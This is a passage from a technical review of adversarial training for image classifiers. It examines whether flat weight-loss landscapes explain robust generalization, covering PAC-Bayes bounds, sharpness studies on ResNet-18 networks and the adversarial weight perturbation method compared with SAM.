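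A bound on the error rate is vacuous if it is above 1, since it then rules nothing out. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds on the ordinary error of smaller networks by optimizing the noise numerically. But the bound of Wu and colleagues can't explain a robust generalization gap of 41 points. It gives a reason to try training for low adversarial loss under perturbed weights, but it doesn't guarantee that this will help.

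Even if the complexity term were small, the bound would cover the average error of networks with noisy weights, not the error of the noise-free network that people use.

### From random noise to the worst direction

The bound contains an average over random noise, whereas AWP moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss. Wu and colleagues connect them by noting that an average is never larger than a maximum:

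$$\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]\ \le\ \max_u \hat R(w+u)$$

For this to be useful, the maximum must cover a limited region, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. With millions of weights, the length of the noise vector is almost always close to σ√d, so the noise almost always falls within a ball of slightly larger radius.

Foret and colleagues carried out this step in full in 2020 for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that minimizes the loss at the worst nearby weights, usually on unattacked data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reproduces their theorem. For k weights and a ball of radius r,

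$$L(w)\ \le\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le r}\hat L(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{r^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln n}{k}}\big)^2\Big)+4\ln\frac n\delta+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}$$

where L is the loss on new data and L̂ the loss on training data. This is a bound for the network without noise. The price is an extra assumption that random noise doesn't lower the average loss on new data. Stutz and colleagues' measurements support that assumption for adversarial loss, because average-case sharpness on test images was positive for the networks they compared. But the complexity term is still about 49 for the same ResNet-18 and a relative radius of 0.005.

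The worst-case rise in loss can also be far above the average rise, in which case most of it is irrelevant to the original bound. If the bound explained why AWP works, random weight perturbation should work at least as well, because it acts on the term in the bound. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, random perturbation barely changed robust test accuracy up to a relative size of 0.3. From 0.6 upward, it flattened the landscape but reduced accuracy on both training and test data. AWP improved test accuracy at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. Its success probably depends on something that the PAC-Bayes argument leaves out.

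### Bounds based on the norms of the weights

Other PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial training have no separate sharpness term. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives one whose complexity term depends on the sizes of the weight matrices and the correlations between weights. The paper's training method, also called S2O, penalizes those correlations.

Flatness still enters such bounds, but indirectly. They start from a result that requires noise in the weights to be small enough that, at least half the time, it changes the network's outputs by less than a quarter of a chosen margin. (The margin is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival.) A network that tolerates more noise can have a smaller divergence and a better bound. The proof then replaces the tolerated noise with a conservative estimate based on each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch its input.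 Two networks with the same norms and correlations therefore get the same complexity term, even if one sits at a much flatter point.

Jin and colleagues state their bound only up to an unspecified constant, so it can't be checked against an actual error rate. Its dependence on depth is still discouraging, because the complexity term contains the product of the layers' squared spectral norms. That product is about 69 billion for an 18-layer network whose layers each have a spectral norm of 2.

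The size of the attack has very little effect on this kind of bound. If every image has norm at most B and the attack changes it by at most ε in that norm, the main part of the complexity term is proportional to B + ε. For CIFAR-10 images, an attack of 8/255 on every colour value makes that part about 3% larger. Such a bound therefore doesn't explain why attacks widen the gap so much, unless adversarial training also makes the weights much larger or more correlated.

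### Does adversarial training itself create sharp points?

The arguments so far concern how sharpness affects test error. For flatness to explain why the gap is so much larger under attack, adversarial training must also produce sharper points than ordinary training does. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) set out to prove this for a linear classifier in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*.

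Logistic regression with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x and has the loss ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If the attacker can move the image by a distance ε in the L2 norm, the worst move is straight toward the decision boundary:

$$x'=x-y\,\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The score's margin falls from y w·x to m = y w·x − ε‖w‖. Let s = 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability that the model gives the wrong class under attack, and let z = yx′. Differentiating the adversarial loss twice gives, for each image,

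$$H=s(1-s)\,zz^\top+\frac{s\,\epsilon}{\|w\|}\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\Big)$$

Ordinary logistic regression has only the first part, with the clean image in place of the attacked one. The part proportional to ε appears because the worst-case image moves when the weights change direction.

Yamada and colleagues then assume that the gradient is zero for every image separately. The gradient is −sz, and they take z to be zero, which makes s equal to ½. The first part of the Hessian disappears and leaves

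$$H=\frac{\epsilon}{2\|w\|}\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\|w\|^2}\Big)$$

The Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along w and ε/(2‖w‖) in every direction perpendicular to w. For a fixed ‖w‖, the landscape's sharpness is proportional to the attack strength ε.

The assumption is very strong. If z is zero, the attack has moved every image exactly to the origin, so the original images in each class must be identical and have length ε. The theorem compares models trained with different values of ε, but no dataset can meet this condition for more than one value.

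The gradient can also approach zero if s does, which happens when the margins grow without limit. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, showed that gradient descent makes the margins grow this way when a linear classifier can separate the classes even under attack. The weights keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the adversarial loss falls toward zero. There is no finite optimum at which to measure the Hessian, and both parts of the Hessian shrink toward zero whatever the size of the attack.

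This also weakens Yamada and colleagues' comparison with random input noise. They proved that the Hessian vanishes at the optimum when the model trains on randomly perturbed images, and concluded that adversarial noise is what sharpens the landscape. But they let s go to zero for random noise and set z to zero for adversarial noise. If s goes to zero in both cases, both landscapes become flat.

The weaker claim that adversarial training can produce a sharper landscape during any finite amount of training still holds, because an attack reduces the margin and the loss is more curved at smaller margins. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.070 at a margin of 2.5. Yamada and colleagues observed this sharpening when they trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The top three eigenvalues rose almost linearly with ε, while random noise of the same size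 had much less effect.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and again the landscape became sharper as the attack grew stronger. The table shows the robust generalization gap in percentage points, with each model tested against the attack size used in its training.

| L-infinity bound | Logistic regression, zeros and ones | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
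| 0 | −0.02 | 5.11 | 3.87 |
| 4/255 | −0.16 | 12.17 | 10.01 |
| 8/255 | −0.12 | 12.83 | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 0.02 | 14.14 | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | −0.05 | 21.95 | 31.34 |

In logistic regression, the only model the theorem covers, the landscape sharpened but almost no gap opened between training and test performance. Yamada and colleagues note that the gap's absolute value grows at larger attack bounds, but the gap there is negative. The model did better on test images than on training images, which they attribute to early stopping. For the ResNets, sharpness and the gap rose together. A closer fit to the training data can't be the reason, because robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 48% as the attack grew stronger. But a stronger attack also makes the task harder, which could raise both sharpness and the gap without one causing the other.

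The theorem's proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, and experiments on them have had mixed results. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, using the full training set for every gradient step. In ordinary training, sharpness generally rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and stayed near it. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first and then gradually fell, in some cases far below 2/η. Small random changes to the training data didn't cause this decline.

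Part of the conflict may come from how Feng and Paudice measured sharpness. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. In logistic regression, holding the examples fixed removes the part of the Hessian proportional to ε. That part is the entire Hessian at Yamada and colleagues' optimum, so the measured sharpness there would be zero. Feng and Paudice also used mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. The full adversarial loss, with the attack recomputed after each change of weights, could therefore still become sharper during training even though their measure trended downward.

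## Evidence that flatter models have smaller robust generalization gaps

The first evidence that flatter models have smaller robust generalization gaps came from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, in which Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss around the weights of a PreAct ResNet-18 every 20 epochs. Until epoch 103, when test robustness peaked, the landscape was very flat and the gap was small. After that, the landscape became sharper as the gap widened to 41 points.

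They saw the same pattern with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with an attack bounded in the L2 norm. The timing depended on the learning-rate schedule. The main run cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100. The gap began to widen after epoch 120 with a cosine schedule, and only after about epoch 175 with a schedule that rises and then falls linearly. In each case, the landscape sharpened at about the same time.

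These delays suggest that a low learning rate may cause both effects. By the paper's formulas, the learning rate had fallen to about 0.035 at epoch 120 of the cosine schedule and about 0.04 at epoch 175 of the other schedule. Small steps let a network fit its training images more closely. They also let it settle at sharper points, because large steps tend to overshoot a narrow valley. Feng and Paudice kept the step size constant and saw sharpness decline late in training, which fits this explanation, though they used a different measure. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because on SVHN test robustness peaked and the landscape started to sharpen at around epoch 10, long before the first learning-rate cut.

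A closer fit to the training images could also make the plots steeper directly, because the plots show the loss on those images. Suppose a random step in the weights leaves two networks with an adversarial loss of 2. If the first started at 1.2 and the second at 0.4, their losses have risen by 0.8 and 1.6. The second network looks twice as sharp only because it had fitted the training images better.

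### Five training methods compared by eye

Wu and colleagues also compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, MART, training on extra unlabeled images, and early stopping. All four alternatives had a smaller gap and a flatter landscape than plain training, and the smaller a method's gap, the flatter its landscape. Two unrelated rankings of five methods have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the researchers judged flatness by eye and didn't calculate sharpness.

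The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape, but it wasn't the most robust on test images because its training robustness was low. Wu and colleagues concluded that a flatter landscape directly reduces the gap but improves test robustness only when training robustness is high. They don't say how high it has to be, which makes the claim harder to test.

Later work sometimes states the condition differently. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) cites earlier studies as showing that flatness leads to a smaller gap when training is sufficient, whereas Wu and colleagues applied the condition to test robustness. The paper's method, which trains on softened labels, produced a flatter plot than plain adversarial training, which it presents as a sign of better robust generalization. But the network trained this way also had a higher average loss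 on the true labels, so its plot may look flatter partly because its predictions are less confident.

### A correlation across 74 networks

Stutz and colleagues tested the relationship using their average-case and worst-case sharpness measures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, usually for 150 epochs and without early stopping, and their supplement lists results for 74 of them. They trained some with methods designed to find flat regions, including AWP, Entropy-SGD and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. For others, they changed the batch size, learning rate, activation function, labels, data augmentation or training attack. They measured adversarial loss and sharpness on the same 1,000 test images.

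Average-case sharpness, measured under attack, had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with adversarial test loss, so a straight line through the data would account for about 72% of the variation in loss. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.87. Average-case sharpness of the loss on clean images had a correlation of only 0.27 with adversarial test loss.

For worst-case sharpness, the Pearson correlation was 0.54, accounting for about 29% of the variation. This was surprising because AWP had worked much better than random weight perturbation. Stutz and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation partly to how sensitive the measure is to perturbation size. The measure also varies between training runs, which lowers the correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that worst-case sharpness matters less.

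The table shows nine of the 19 networks in the paper's main results, all at the end of training. Weight clipping limits the size of every weight, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function.

| Method | Robust test error (%) | Robust training error (%) | Adversarial test loss | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
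| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 1.3 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 56.2 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 39.0 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| SiLU | 60.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

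The six networks with the lowest test error also have the lowest average-case sharpness. The relationship is much less exact between individual networks. The networks trained with label noise and with extra unlabeled images have almost the same average-case sharpness, but their test errors differ by more than 7 points. The network trained with AWP has nearly four times the worst-case sharpness of the one trained with AutoAugment, but almost the same test error. The SiLU network is sharper than the plain one by the average-case measure and flatter by the worst-case measure.

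### The bend at a loss of 2.3

Sharpness and adversarial loss have a correlation of 0.85. Flatter networks also tend to have lower robust error, but the slope of that relationship changes at a loss of about 2.3.

This value, about 2.3, is ln 10, the loss of a uniform guess over ten classes. If the loss on an image is above it, the correct class has a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share more than 0.9, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct class and the network misclassifies the image. Reducing the loss can't correct the mistake unless the loss falls below 2.3.

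The average loss over many images doesn't determine the error as strictly, but the relationship between the two still appears nonlinear in the averages that Stutz and colleagues report. From plain adversarial training to label smoothing, adversarial loss falls by 1.8 and robust error by only 1.6 percentage points. From label smoothing to training with extra unlabeled images, the loss falls by only 0.9, but the error falls by 12.3 points.

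Of the 74 networks, 40 had an adversarial test loss above 2.3. Among these, a network with a lower loss can have a higher error. For example, a network with the GeLU activation function had a loss of 4.3 and an error of 61.1%, while another, trained with attacks that stopped one step after the predicted label changed, had a loss of 3.3 and an error of 67.1%.

Confidence may also account for part of the correlation, because it affects both sharpness and loss. For example, if a two-class classifier scores the wrong class 3 points higher than the correct one, its loss on that image is ln(1 + e³), or about 3.0. A weight perturbation that widens the difference to 4 raises the loss to about 4.0. Doubling the final layer's weights doubles both scores, so the original loss becomes about 6.0, and the same relative perturbation raises it to about 8.0. Both the loss and its rise have doubled, but the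 classifier makes the same mistake. The sharpness measures don't correct for this effect, because they are invariant to rescaling only when it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Label smoothing had roughly this effect in the experiments. It reduced both adversarial loss and average-case sharpness by a little under half, with little change in robust error. Some of the 0.85 correlation could therefore come from differences in confidence that have little to do with how many attacked images a network classifies correctly.

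### Changing one setting at a time

Stutz and colleagues also varied the strength of individual methods. This comparison is cleaner than one between, say, AutoAugment and TRADES, because most of the training procedure stays the same. They report that more robust settings were generally flatter, with weight clipping as an exception. The table gives results for five settings from their supplement, with values in the same order in every column. Self-supervision trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated as well as what it shows, and its strength is the weight given to the rotation task.

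| Setting | Values | Average-case sharpness | Robust test error (%) | Robust training error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP perturbation size | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 1.44, 0.54, 0.35 | 58.7, 55.0, 54.3 | 18.3, 31.8, 43.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 | 1.30, 0.90, 0.51 | 61.0, 58.9, 58.1 | 13.3, 23.2, 32.8 |
| TRADES penalty | 1, 3, 6, 9 | 0.78, 0.71, 0.57, 0.45 | 61.9, 59.1, 56.7, 55.0 | 20.7, 15.5, 15.8, 18.8 |
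| Self-supervision | 2, 4, 8 | 0.47, 0.34, 0.29 | 58.7, 57.1, 59.0 | 36.6, 45.0, 53.3 |
| Batch size | 64, 16, 8 | 1.14, 1.41, 1.55 | 61.1, 59.0, 58.2 | 11.1, 24.5, 31.4 |

Stronger AWP and stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced both sharpness and test error. They also made the networks fit the training images less closely, so either the lower sharpness or the looser fit could explain the lower test error.

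TRADES gives better evidence for a link between flatness and robust generalization. As its penalty increased from 1 to 9, test error fell by almost 7 points and average-case sharpness fell from 0.78 to 0.45, while robust training error stayed between 15.5% and 20.7%. This makes looser fitting a less obvious explanation, but it remains possible because adversarial loss on training images rose from 0.38 to 0.58. TRADES also changes the training objective, which could improve robustness whether or not it flattens the landscape.

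The strongest self-supervision setting had the flattest landscape of the three but the highest test error. It also had the lowest adversarial test loss, 1.58, so it fits the correlation between flatness and loss but not the claim that flatter networks make fewer errors. Its training error of 53.3% suggests that the second task interfered with learning the first. The differences in test error are small for a sample of 1,000 images, but they are no evidence that the extra flatness helped.

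Reducing the batch size from 64 to 8 made the networks sharper, yet test error fell by about 3 points, the opposite of what flatness would predict. The networks also fitted the training images less closely, which would predict lower test error.

With weight clipping, a tighter limit lowered test error but appeared to raise average-case sharpness. Worst-case sharpness fell, as expected, and Stutz and colleagues concluded that a successful method needs at least one kind of flatness. This is a weaker version of the hypothesis, because a successful method contradicts it only if it lacks both kinds. The rise in average-case sharpness is also uncertain. The supplement reports a value of exactly 0 for the loosest limit, which is hard to believe for a network with a worst-case sharpness of 8.61. The other two limits gave 0.26 and 0.41, a difference no larger than measurement noise produced in the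 rescaling test.

### Early stopping and flatter weights

Stutz and colleagues also measured sharpness during training. For the plain network, the best checkpoint came at epoch 60, when the learning rate first dropped. Average-case and worst-case sharpness then rose together with adversarial test loss. This agrees with the plots of Wu and colleagues without relying on judging a curve by eye. AWP, self-supervision and extra unlabeled images reduced or avoided both the overfitting and the increase in sharpness. Label smoothing was again an exception, because it prevented much of the sharpening but adversarial test loss still rose.

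Wherever early stopping improved robustness, it also chose flatter weights from the same training run, as measured by average-case sharpness. For plain adversarial training, it reduced robust test error from 62.8% to 54.6%. The researchers chose the best epoch by saving the weights every five epochs and testing them on 500 images that they didn't use for the final evaluation.

The researchers found that flatter networks, as measured by average-case sharpness, generally had a smaller difference in adversarial test loss between the last and best epochs. Flatter networks also had a smaller gap between training and test adversarial loss. This gap was smaller both because the more robust networks had a lower test loss and because their training loss did not get close to zero. Flatness is therefore related to the smaller gap partly because flatter networks performed worse on the training data.

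The paper sorts the 19 networks in its main results into three groups by their robust test error at the end of training. The last column below gives the mean error when the researchers stopped the same training runs early.

| Group | Networks | Average-case sharpness, last epoch | Robust test error, last epoch (%) | Robust test error, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 0.40 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
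| Average | 5 | 0.69 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| Poor | 7 | 1.21 | 61.0 | 54.4 |

At the last epoch, the poor group was three times as sharp as the good group, and its error was almost 7 points higher. With early stopping, the difference in error was less than 1 point, and the poor group did better than the average group. One network in the good group had the advantage of training with extra unlabeled images. Without that network, the good group's mean early-stopped error is 54.4%, the same as the poor group's.

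Sharpness at the last epoch thus mainly distinguishes networks that have overfitted from those that haven't. This is useful if training has to run to the end, but it does little to identify which method produces the most robust checkpoint. Flatness may still play a role, because early stopping made the poor group's networks both flatter and more robust.

Nearly all these comparisons use sharpness measured on test images. Stutz and colleagues found a weaker relationship between adversarial test loss and sharpness on training images, but they give no correlation coefficient for it.

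### Early-stopped models from other researchers

The correlation might also hold for only one architecture, so Stutz and colleagues measured eight CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks. Other groups had trained these models with early stopping, often using larger architectures. Stutz and colleagues report that the models were consistently more robust and flatter than their own networks.

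All eight RobustBench models have lower robust error and lower average-case sharpness than the plain network at its last epoch, which has a robust error of 62.8% and a sharpness of 1.21. However, this comparison mixes the effect of early stopping with differences in architecture and training data. The eight models are also not consistently more robust or flatter than the best of the paper's own networks. One of them, trained with a fast one-step attack, has a robust error of 57.6%, compared with 54.3% for the ResNet-18 with AWP. The most robust of the eight has an average-case sharpness of 0.70, twice that of the AWP network.

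Among the eight models, however, flatter ones tend to have a higher adversarial test loss. The Pearson correlation between average-case sharpness and this loss, calculated here from the published figures, is −0.84. The most robust model, which was trained with extra unlabeled images, has a robust error of 40.8% and the highest average-case sharpness. The least robust has an error of 57.6% and a sharpness of only 0.30.

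One unusual model, which uses hypersphere embedding to constrain the network's internal features, contributes to that result. It has by far the lowest average-case sharpness, 0.08. It classifies about 85% of clean test images correctly but has a loss of 1.84 on them, so its predictions must be very unconfident, which may be why its sharpness is so low. Without this model the correlation is still about −0.78, but eight models that differ in architecture, data and training method are too few to establish a general rule. They do show that the strong positive correlation among the 74 ResNet-18 networks doesn't necessarily extend to early-stopped models.

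### What else changed with sharpness

Many of the 74 networks use the same method at different strengths, but the reported p-value of less than 10⁻²¹ assumes they are independent tests of the flatness hypothesis. A correlation this strong is still very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the p-value doesn't show whether flatness makes a network robust.

Methods such as AWP and Entropy-SGD come closest to a causal test because they were designed to flatten the landscape. Compared with plain adversarial training, they lowered both average-case sharpness and robust test error. But they also raised robust training error, from 10.7% to 43.1% with AWP and to 46.1% with Entropy-SGD. Stutz and colleagues found more generally that networks that overfitted less usually had a higher adversarial loss on training images. They suggested that strong regularization works because it finds flatter minima.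 The same results would appear if strong regularization limited the training fit, which then led to both flatness and better test robustness.

Some later papers state the finding more broadly than the measurements allow. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites Stutz and colleagues for the claim that adversarially robust models have lower curvature in weight space. Stutz and colleagues' sharpness results point in that direction for the ResNet-18 networks, but their direct measure of curvature, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the clean loss, did not correlate with robustness across networks.

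Separating flatness from training fit requires comparing networks that fit the training data equally well but differ in sharpness, or that are equally sharp but differ in fit. Stutz and colleagues chose their networks to cover popular training methods and settings, and most of those methods changed sharpness and fit together.

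## Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues designed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to flatten the landscape directly. Before each update, AWP moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, then computes the update at the shifted weights. This raised robust test accuracy on all three datasets they tested, though a looser fit to the training data could explain part of the gain.

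### The objective

Wu and colleagues start by adding a sharpness term to the adversarial loss ρ(w), where v is a perturbation of the weights:

$$\min_w\Big\{\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\Big\}=\min_w\ \rho(w+v)$$

The loss at the unperturbed weights cancels, so training only has to minimize the loss at the perturbed ones. AWP looks for the worst perturbation within a bound on each layer:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v\in V}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big),\qquad V=\{v:\ \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l\}$$

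The attack changes each image separately, but all the images share one v. The worst v is therefore the one that raises the average loss most, even if it lowers the loss on some images.

AWP is designed to give up some training fit for flatness, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the loss has two valleys, one with curvature 2 and one with curvature 100, and v can have a magnitude of up to 0.05. At the bottom of a valley, the worst perturbation raises the loss by ½ × curvature × 0.05², which is 0.0025 in the wide valley and 0.125 in the narrow one. Even if the wide valley's lowest loss is 0.1 higher, the AWP objective is still lower there, whereas the plain adversarial training objective is lower in the narrow valley.

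### One training step

With the default settings, training on a batch has four steps:

1. PGD-10 attacks the images using the current weights.
2. Training computes the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights and moves each layer uphill by γ times the layer's norm.
3. It computes a second gradient at the perturbed weights, using the same attacked images.
4. It takes a normal descent step with the second gradient and then removes the perturbation.

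If g_l is the first gradient for layer l, η is the learning rate and ρ is now the loss on the batch, this gives

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|},\qquad w\ \leftarrow\ (w+v)-\eta\,\nabla\rho(w+v)-v$$

For example, a layer with two weights, 6 and 8, has norm 10. With γ = 0.005, the perturbation has length 0.05. If the first gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04) and the weights move to (6.03, 7.96). If the second gradient, computed there, is (0.5, −0.6) and the learning rate is 0.1, the descent step takes the weights to (5.98, 8.02), and removing the perturbation leaves (5.95, 8.06). Plain adversarial training would have used the first gradient and ended at (5.97, 8.04).

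As one NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* pointed out, the weight perturbation v cancels out of the update, so it only changes where training computes the gradient. AWP computes it at w + v instead of at the current weights w. Because the loss surface is curved, these two gradients differ by approximately Hv, where H is the Hessian of the loss. If the loss were linear in the weights, AWP and plain adversarial training would take the same step.

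Training can also use several ascent steps and project any layer's perturbation that exceeds its limit back to the boundary. The default step size is γ divided by the number of ascent steps. In the example layer, five steps would each have length 0.01, so together they couldn't exceed 0.05. Wu and colleagues found almost the same test robustness with one, five and ten steps. Measuring the perturbation in the L1 instead of the L2 norm also made almost no difference.

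### Reused attacks and training time

The second gradient uses images that PGD attacked with the unperturbed weights. As in the landscape plots that reused adversarial examples, this makes the loss at the perturbed weights too low, so default AWP only approximates its objective. Attacking the images again after perturbing the weights, then recomputing the perturbation, would approximate it more closely. Wu and colleagues tried two and three such rounds and found little improvement over one, probably because the old attacks are still close to the worst ones at these small perturbation sizes.

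AWP adds little computation because it reuses the attacks. PGD-10 needs ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update needs one more. AWP adds a twelfth pass, or about 9% more computation, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 8% extra training time. Two NeurIPS reviewers had expected the computation to roughly double, as it would with a second round of attack and perturbation, which brings the total to 23 passes.

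### How AWP differs from SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a very similar method, SAM, for ordinary training. It solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le r}L(w+v)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

where L is the ordinary training loss, r is a fixed radius and the last term penalizes large weights. Like AWP, SAM takes one step uphill, computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Both methods treat v as a constant when they compute that gradient, although v itself depends on the weights. Foret and colleagues dropped the terms for this dependence to save time. In an initial experiment, they were surprised to find that including the terms made the results worse.

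SAM usually trains on clean images, whereas AWP trains on attacked ones. SAM also limits the perturbation with one radius for all the weights together, so layers with larger gradients move further, while AWP moves every layer by the same fraction of its norm. Suppose a network has one layer with norm 10 and gradient length 0.3, and another with norm 1 and gradient length 0.4. The table compares SAM at r = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues found to be a solid default, with AWP at γ = 0.005.

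| Layer | SAM: distance moved | SAM: share of layer norm | AWP: distance moved | AWP: share of layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 10, gradient 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Norm 1, gradient 0.4 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Wu and colleagues chose relative limits because weights differ in size across layers and because of the rescaling problem. AWP's limits adjust when weights are rescaled, unlike SAM's radius.

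SAM also roughly doubles training time, because it needs two passes per update where ordinary training needs one. An extra pass adds proportionally much less time to adversarial training, where the attack already takes up most of the time.

### Gains at the best and last checkpoints

The main experiments compared PreAct ResNet-18 models trained for 200 epochs with and without AWP. The table shows robust test accuracy in percent against PGD-20, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy. The L2 attacks have a bound of 128/255.

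| Dataset and attack norm | Plain, best | AWP, best | Plain, last | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| SVHN, L-infinity | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.33 | 45.60 | 35.27 | 44.66 |
| SVHN, L2 | 66.87 | 72.57 | 65.03 | 67.73 |

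On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity attack, AWP raised accuracy at the last checkpoint by 10.3 points. Most of this gain came from reduced overfitting. Accuracy fell 8.35 points between the best and last checkpoints without AWP and only 0.66 with it, which accounts for 7.7 points of the gain. The other 2.6 points are the improvement at the best checkpoint, which is all that AWP adds for someone who already uses early stopping.

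The share of AWP's gain already present at the best checkpoint varies between datasets. On SVHN with the L-infinity attack, it was about half. With the L2 attack on SVHN, the AWP network lost more accuracy late in training than the plain one, 4.8 points against 1.8, but from a much higher peak. AWP therefore doesn't always reduce robust overfitting, even when it improves robustness.

The gain at the best checkpoint sets AWP apart from the other regularizers that Wu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for the L-infinity attack. The L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights.

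| Method | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) | Clean accuracy, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| L1 penalty | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 |
| L2 penalty | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| Cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| Mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

All four alternatives reduced overfitting, but none clearly improved the best checkpoint. AWP's 2.6-point advantage at that checkpoint is large compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.2 to 0.4 points. This is evidence that AWP does more than a generic regularizer. The paper also reports that AWP produced smaller weights in the deeper layers, but the penalties on weight size didn't have the same benefit.

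AWP lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points in this setting. A NeurIPS reviewer called this trade-off a weakness, since a method can gain robustness by giving up accuracy on clean images. The trade-off can't fully explain AWP's robustness gain, because cutout and mixup lowered clean accuracy more without improving robustness. With the L2 attack, AWP improved both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets.

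Wu and colleagues give the perturbation size γ as 0.01 in the main experiment, but report identical CIFAR-10 results for γ = 0.005 in the comparison with other regularizers. One of the values is probably a mistake.

### Larger networks and stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues also added AWP to five training methods on larger WideResNets and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Two of the methods used additional data. One fine-tuned a pre-trained network, and the other, RST, combined the TRADES loss with unlabeled images.

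| Method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | With AWP (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | −0.50 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | +0.71 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | +0.26 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | +0.44 |
| RST, extra unlabeled images | 59.53 | 60.05 | −1.44 |

These figures come from the best checkpoints, so they mostly exclude the benefit of preventing late overfitting. The gains range from half a point to about three. The smallest is for RST, perhaps because its extra images already provide some of the same benefit. But pre-training also used additional data, and AWP still improved it by 2.5 points.

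A defence can appear robust merely because its gradients mislead the attack. This is unlikely for AWP, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses only the network's outputs. AWP also improved accuracy for all five methods against SPSA, which doesn't need gradients either.

In 2020, the AWP networks ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without additional data. Networks trained on generated images have since overtaken them, but the method remained influential. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey of the field, lists adversarial and random weight perturbation as separate groups of training methods.

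### Choosing the perturbation size

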